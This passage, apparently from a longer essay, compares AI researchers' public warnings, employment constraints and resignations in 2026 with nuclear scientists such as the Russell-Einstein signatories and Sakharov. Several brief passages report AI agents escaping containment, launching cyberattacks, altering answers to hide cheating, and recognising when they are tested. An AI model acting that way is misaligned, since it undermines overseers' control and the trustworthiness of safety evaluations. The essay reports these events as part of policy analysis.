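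On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic has also paused public releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

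Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards a law he would like Congress to pass. The law would require companies to assess risks, test and audit their models, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier. The Accord includes voluntary versions of some of these requirements but no speed limits.

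Anthropic's six-week delay puts it at a real disadvantage in a close race, and shows that a company can resist the pressure not to slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. The delay will do little to slow AI as a whole. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a twentieth of its length. A small effect is to be expected, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors can keep training. But Anthropic also gets six weeks to work on security and alignment before it trains the model, which could make the model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

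## How AI researchers' position differs from the nuclear scientists'

Dario Amodei asked the US government for the means to slow AI development while running one of the companies that would have to slow down. None of the eleven signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto had a comparable job, and most worked for universities or had retired.

| Signatory | Position in 1955 |
|---|---|
| Max Born | Retired from the University of Edinburgh |
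| Percy Bridgman | Retired from Harvard University |
| Albert Einstein | Retired from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton; died that April |
| Leopold Infeld | Professor at the University of Warsaw |
| Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Professor at the Collège de France in Paris |
| Hermann Muller | Professor at Indiana University |
| Linus Pauling | Professor at the California Institute of Technology |
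| Cecil Powell | Professor at the University of Bristol |
| Joseph Rotblat | Professor at St Bartholomew's Hospital Medical College in London |
| Bertrand Russell | Writer with no regular employer |
| Hideki Yukawa | Professor at Kyoto University |

None of them was developing weapons in 1955, though several had done military research during the war. Rotblat had worked at Los Alamos, and Yukawa had worked on the Japanese navy's uranium project. Pauling had worked on explosives and rocket propellants, and Einstein had advised the US Navy on explosives. A university post gave only partial protection. Pauling gave up the chairmanship of his chemistry division in 1958 under pressure over his politics, though he kept his professorship.

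The signatories could speak freely partly because they no longer knew what the weapons laboratories were doing. Rotblat had to work out the design of the Bravo bomb from a Japanese scientist's measurements.

### Employees, executives and professors

The people who signed the pacing letter of July 2026 knew a great deal about the systems they were worried about. According to a copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier*, 533 of the first 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta, so these four companies employed 98% of them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so roughly one in ten of its staff had signed.

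The letter's signatories did not fully agree about pacing research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them left on the letter's website. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for pacing should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one.

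The best-known signatories of AI statements include both professors and executives.

| Signatory | Position in 2026 | Statements signed include |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor at the University of Toronto; left Google in 2023 | Extinction statement of 2023, scientists' appeal of October 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the University of Montreal; founder of LawZero, a non-profit | Pause letter and extinction statement of 2023, scientists' appeal of October 2026 |
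| Stuart Russell | Professor at the University of California, Berkeley | Autonomous weapons letter of 2015, pause letter of 2023 |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Autonomous weapons letter of 2015, extinction statement of 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Extinction statement of 2023, pacing letter of 2026 |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Pacing letter of 2026 |
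| Dawn Song | Professor at Berkeley and a vice-president at Meta | Pacing letter of 2026 |

Hinton and Bengio have the kind of independence that most of the Manifesto's signatories had. In October they called for companies to make security breaches public (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026), and neither had an employer in the industry who could object. Bengio is not free of all interests, though. LawZero, which he set up to build trustworthy AI, has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The money doesn't depend on selling AI, but it comes from the sort of governments he is trying to persuade.

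Scientists outside the AI companies also depend on those companies for evidence. On 23 September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* adds that the companies "admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Much of what he told the Council was public because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and let METR investigate it.

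### Andrei Sakharov

The closest nuclear parallel to an AI company employee is Andrei Sakharov, who worked at a secret Soviet weapons laboratory from 1950 to 1968. He helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and believed at the time that his country needed one to balance the American bomb.

By the late 1950s Sakharov was worried about fallout. In a 1958 article he calculated the harm that radioactive carbon from nuclear tests would do over thousands of years, and he came to estimate that each megaton would eventually claim about 10,000 victims. The authorities let him publish because Moscow had just stopped testing and the article attacked the American idea of a "clean" bomb.

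Sakharov's other objections were private and mostly failed. In the autumn of 1958 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme, took Sakharov's case against resuming tests to Nikita Khrushchev, who rejected it. In 1961 Sakharov objected to Khrushchev directly, and Khrushchev rebuffed him. In September 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a large test because it nearly duplicated another. He reached Khrushchev by telephone, but the test went ahead.

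Sakharov thought that one piece of his private advice had done some good. In 1962 a colleague suggested that Moscow propose a test ban that did not cover underground tests, and Sakharov passed the idea on to the minister in charge of the weapons programme. He was proud of having contributed to the 1963 treaty. But the United States had been offering such a ban since 1959, so Khrushchev did not need Sakharov to tell him about it.

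In July 1967 Sakharov urged the Soviet leadership in a letter to accept the American proposal to limit missile defences. He also asked to publish an article on the subject, and the leadership refused. The letter shows that a leading weapons scientist had made the case for limits to Soviet leaders five years before the ABM Treaty. It is not evidence that Pugwash scientists passed the argument on, because Sakharov did not belong to the Soviet Pugwash group.

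In 1968 Andrei Sakharov released his essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom* without asking for permission. It circulated in typescript in the Soviet Union, and *The New York Times* printed it that July. He warned that a nuclear war would be suicidal, criticised missile defences, and argued that humanity could survive only if the rival systems cooperated and people could think and speak freely. Within weeks the authorities barred him from the weapons laboratory. In 1969 he returned to an academic institute in Moscow as an ordinary senior researcher. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 and spent most of the 1980s in internal exile, by then mainly because of his human rights work and his criticism of the war in Afghanistan.

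There is no good evidence that Sakharov's essay changed Soviet weapons policy. Moscow accepted limits on missile defences four years later, but it had other reasons. Private access hadn't given Sakharov much influence either, although he had designed the country's most powerful weapons and could telephone the head of government.

AI employees risk far less than Sakharov did. The Soviet state was his only possible employer and could send him into exile, while they can move to a rival, a university or a non-profit. But their reasons for staying resemble his. Sakharov feared what would happen if only the Americans had the hydrogen bomb, and many AI researchers fear what will happen if a less careful company or China builds the most capable AI first.

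### What employees agree not to say

AI companies restrain their employees mainly through contracts. Confidentiality terms forbid employees to reveal, for example, how a company trains its models or what an unreleased model can do. A non-disparagement term can also forbid former employees to criticise the company, even if the criticism reveals no secrets.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

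Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that the company had never used it to take anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Publicity worked quickly, probably because OpenAI had to keep recruiting people who could read the same articles. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms and said it was removing them.

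On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four things:

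- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The last request was the boldest, because it would have let an employee decide when the internal process had failed. No frontier company appears to have accepted it in full.

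### Legal protection in California and the EU

Lawmakers have since given employees some protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report dangers internally and anonymously, and tell those who do each month how the company is responding.

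California's law has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models would usually have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. It also covers only reports to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on them, not to journalists or the public.

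The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect people who go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or who reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent. That is closer to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. But it protects only people who report breaches of EU law, and most employees of the leading companies work in California or London.

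Neither law was written for open declarations. The signers of the pacing letter were giving an opinion about the whole industry and had no secret or breach to report. California separately forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and this ban may well cover signing a letter to the government. An employer can still pass someone over for promotion or for a sensitive project, and the employee may never be able to prove why.

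Nearly a quarter of the pacing letter's first 1,134 signatories (267) withheld their names from the public list, even though OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Some may have feared their managers, and others online harassment or visa problems. Six of the thirteen "Right to Warn" signatories were also anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. That letter criticised the signatories' employers more directly, which may explain the larger share, though thirteen people are too few to be sure. At least two of its named signatories, Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, signed the pacing letter two years later.

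An anonymous signature adds to the total but gives the reader no way to judge the signatory. The Manifesto would have been almost worthless without names, because its authority came from who signed it.

### Shares, dismissal and loss of access

Employees may have financial reasons to keep quiet even when no contract requires it. AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares, usually in stages, so someone who resigns may give up a large sum. Those who stay have a reason to avoid saying anything that would lower the share price. These incentives matter more since Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion.

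Employees can also lose their jobs. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that all three worked on safety and that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

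It is unclear what the dismissed employees shared or why, so they may have committed an ordinary breach of confidence or been trying to warn people. Companies have good reasons to guard secrets, since a rival or a foreign government could use a leaked method to catch up. But the "Right to Warn" signatories had recipients like outside safety organisations in mind, and the Californian law does not protect reports to them. Other employees will have noticed the dismissals either way.

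A researcher who leaves an AI company loses access to unreleased models and to the people who build them. Robert Oppenheimer lost similar access when the US government revoked his security clearance. In AI the loss may matter sooner, because a former employee's knowledge can be out of date within months.

### Are insiders believable?

Employees who warn the public about their own companies are more credible witnesses because they have seen systems that outsiders have not and usually have something to lose. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had signed the pacing letter under his own name six weeks earlier.

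Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six months. He told her he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused it of irresponsibility too.

The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it is unlikely to have wanted its head of alignment to say this publicly.

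Coxon's resignation is better evidence that he was sincere than that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He argued that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners, but an outsider could have made the same argument. His inside knowledge was more useful on narrower points. He said, for instance, that models often recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results harder to trust.

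Critics suspect that the industry issues warnings to get favourable rules. A large company can afford audits and licences that would ruin a small one, and a warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win such rules. In September 2026 he suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

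If Sacks meant that Anthropic had arranged it, that seems unlikely, because it was an odd time for the company to want an employee to call it irresponsible. Campaigners may have helped Coxon with publicity, but that would not make him insincere. Sacks also had an interest of his own, because he was defending an administration that had refused to regulate.

The suspicion is more reasonable when it concerns executives. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses the companies of a different kind of insincerity. He complains in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits. Sacks's theory that the companies want regulation and Bores's that they are fighting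 it could both be partly right if the companies like rules in general but oppose the ones that would cost them most.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His essay appeared within days of the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI promoted as a great leap forward. His motives are hard to judge because he may have believed every word, but the company still benefited from the impression that its models were frighteningly good. Lobbying records are a better guide to what a company wants than its scientists' essays. A warning is also more convincing if its author supports a binding rule that would hurt their own company, such as the speed limits that Amodei now says Congress should impose.

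Critics accuse AI insiders of serving their employers, much as opponents of the nuclear declarations accused Pauling and other signatories of serving Moscow. Either accusation lets people dismiss a warning without asking whether it is true.

### Leaving

Hinton was 75 when he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. He said the company had acted very responsibly. He told *The New York Times* that he partly regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Hinton was near the end of his career and already famous, so he risked less by resigning than most researchers would. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, which gave him an even larger audience.

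Coxon was almost unknown, but by the day after his announcement his post had over 115 million views. Views count how often a post appears on screens, and many people may have scrolled past it. Still, it drew far more attention than the pacing letter, which had more than a thousand signatories, several of them famous, probably in part because Coxon gave up his job. Four days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He gave other reasons and had probably been thinking about it for longer than that, but the resignation had made the subject hard for him to avoid.

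David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at OpenAI, left the company soon afterwards. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and should work with the rigour of a nuclear power station (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He complained mainly that people rushed from one launch to the next without taking proper care, and told an NPR interviewer that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

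Robinson's testimony is more specific than Coxon's. He wrote the documents in which OpenAI tells the public how safe its models are, so he knew how much time the writers had and what happened when they raised problems.

On 8 October Bengio addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He suspected that many people in the companies were now reasoning the same way. This is a fair warning about motives, since someone with a very large salary and fascinating work will find it easy to believe that staying helps humanity, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Bengio also runs a non-profit that could hire some of the people who leave.

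Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluators at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. At METR he could keep working on the same problems without working for an AI company, though METR still needs the companies' consent to examine their systems.

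### The case for staying

People who stay usually argue that someone will build the technology anyway, so careful people should be among the builders. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 largely because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and they built a competitor. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted to create "a race to the top on safety", which means pushing other companies to be careful by showing that a careful company can succeed.

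Safety researchers also have a practical reason to stay. They need access to the most capable models to find out how they can fail, and they can fix a problem before release instead of objecting to it afterwards. If all the worried employees left, their replacements would probably worry less.

How much a company loses when someone leaves depends on their job. Coxon trained models, so his departure took a little labour away from work he thought was moving too fast. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may release the same models at nearly the same time, but with less testing. Bengio aimed his advice at the people who care most about safety, many of whom do that testing. The advice therefore makes most sense if they can do equally useful work outside the companies, or if their leaving persuades the public and governments to act.

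The argument for staying is also easy to abuse, because every company can make it by pointing to the others. Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger and the lack of a plan, but disagreed about whether to keep working. An employee could guard against self-deception by deciding in advance what would justify resigning, such as the release of a model that failed its safety tests. Safety researchers would also have less need to work for AI companies if outside evaluators got the same access as employees, as Amodei has promised at Anthropic.

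Many in the AI safety movement no longer believe in Anthropic's race to the top. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise the pacing letter that Anthropic's chief executive signed.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.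 By 24 November the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Like the Manifesto, the statement was signed by people who disagree about a great deal. Some want AI to develop faster, so they may object more to what they see as Anthropic's hypocrisy than to its technology. The statement did not stop the share sale. Anthropic announced the delay to its next model twelve days later, but there is no direct evidence that the statement was a reason.

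A declaration aimed at one company can put more pressure on it than an appeal to every government, because the company could lose customers and recruits. It can also harm the company that says the most about the danger, and discourage its competitors from discussing it.

### Talks between Western and Chinese scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a rough counterpart to Pugwash. The scientists at the first meeting, in England in October 2023, included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

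Participants at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The participants noted that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to prevent a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. Neither the United States nor China has made the red lines binding.

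Unlike the Pugwash scientists, who did most of their work off the record, participants in these dialogues publish a statement after each meeting. The dialogues are therefore partly public declarations, and participants have less room to try out ideas their governments might dislike.

Other talks have been more discreet. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. These discussions may have contributed to the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, but American and Chinese officials were also meeting, and no public record shows where the idea came from.

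The Chinese participants may have the kind of access to government that mattered in Moscow. Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work. For the Western participants, access to governments is no longer enough. An American physicist who persuaded the White House in the 1960s had persuaded the owner of the weapons, but an agreement on AI would also need the cooperation of several companies. The companies' employees know most about what is feasible, but their contracts limit what they can tell a Chinese colleague.

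So far these talks have produced nothing as concrete as the black boxes of 1962, partly because of distrust. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Coxon thought that fear of China within the industry was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. Even without an agreement, unofficial talks could give each side better information about whether the other would slow down.

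### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. It finds the comparison useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The differences also affect what a declaration by AI researchers can achieve.

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so Eisenhower could stop American tests himself. Private companies build the most capable AI, and a president who wanted to slow them would need new laws or their consent. The companies can lobby against such laws, and hundreds of millions of customers find their products useful, whereas nobody outside the weapons programmes depended on nuclear tests. But a company can act without waiting for any government, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model, and its employees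 can pressure it directly.

Compliance is in most ways harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons. Other countries could detect an atmospheric nuclear test from its debris, but a data centre gives off nothing that shows what its computers are calculating. Software is also easy to copy and quick to change. Hatz cites one researcher, Baker, who thinks that if governments focused on chips, checking compliance could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them helps little once somebody has released a finished model.

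Counting chips would help enforce a limit on the size of training runs. It would do much less to address the pacing letter's main concern, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers one hour and to automate AI research the next. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing without learning the company's secrets. Fear of spying also obstructed inspections in the test ban talks.

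Experts also disagree more about AI than they did about nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima nobody could doubt that a nuclear bomb would destroy a city, and scientists argued about narrower questions, such as how much harm small doses of radiation do. Hatz reports that several authors see no comparable consensus on the risks of AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, though many put it much higher and many close to zero. Opinions may have moved a good deal in the three years since. But a government that wants to do nothing can still find a distinguished scientist who agrees, as American presidents could turn to Edward Teller.

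The Manifesto's signatories warned about weapons that existed, while the pacing letter was mainly about systems that nobody had built yet. In this respect AI researchers resemble the physicists of the early 1940s more than those of 1955. An early warning leaves more time to act but is harder to prove. Hatz cites Grace's study of Leo Szilard, who tried, with limited or ambiguous success, to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb.

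Rivals may also distrust an appeal from the country or company in the lead. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it suspected that the Americans wanted to preserve their advantage. Chinese officials and smaller companies could easily raise the same objection to a proposal by Anthropic and OpenAI to limit the speed of AI research. Bengio is better placed than Amodei to answer it because he doesn't lead a company that would benefit.

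The danger from AI is also less visible than fallout. In 1954 people in Japan could see that fishermen were ill and that merchants were throwing away tuna. Most people could not have noticed the Hugging Face break-in without reading about it. AI is also harder to investigate independently. Yasushi Nishiwaki could take a train and measure the fallout himself with a Geiger counter, and the US government could not prevent him, but nobody can examine an unreleased AI model without permission from the company that owns it.
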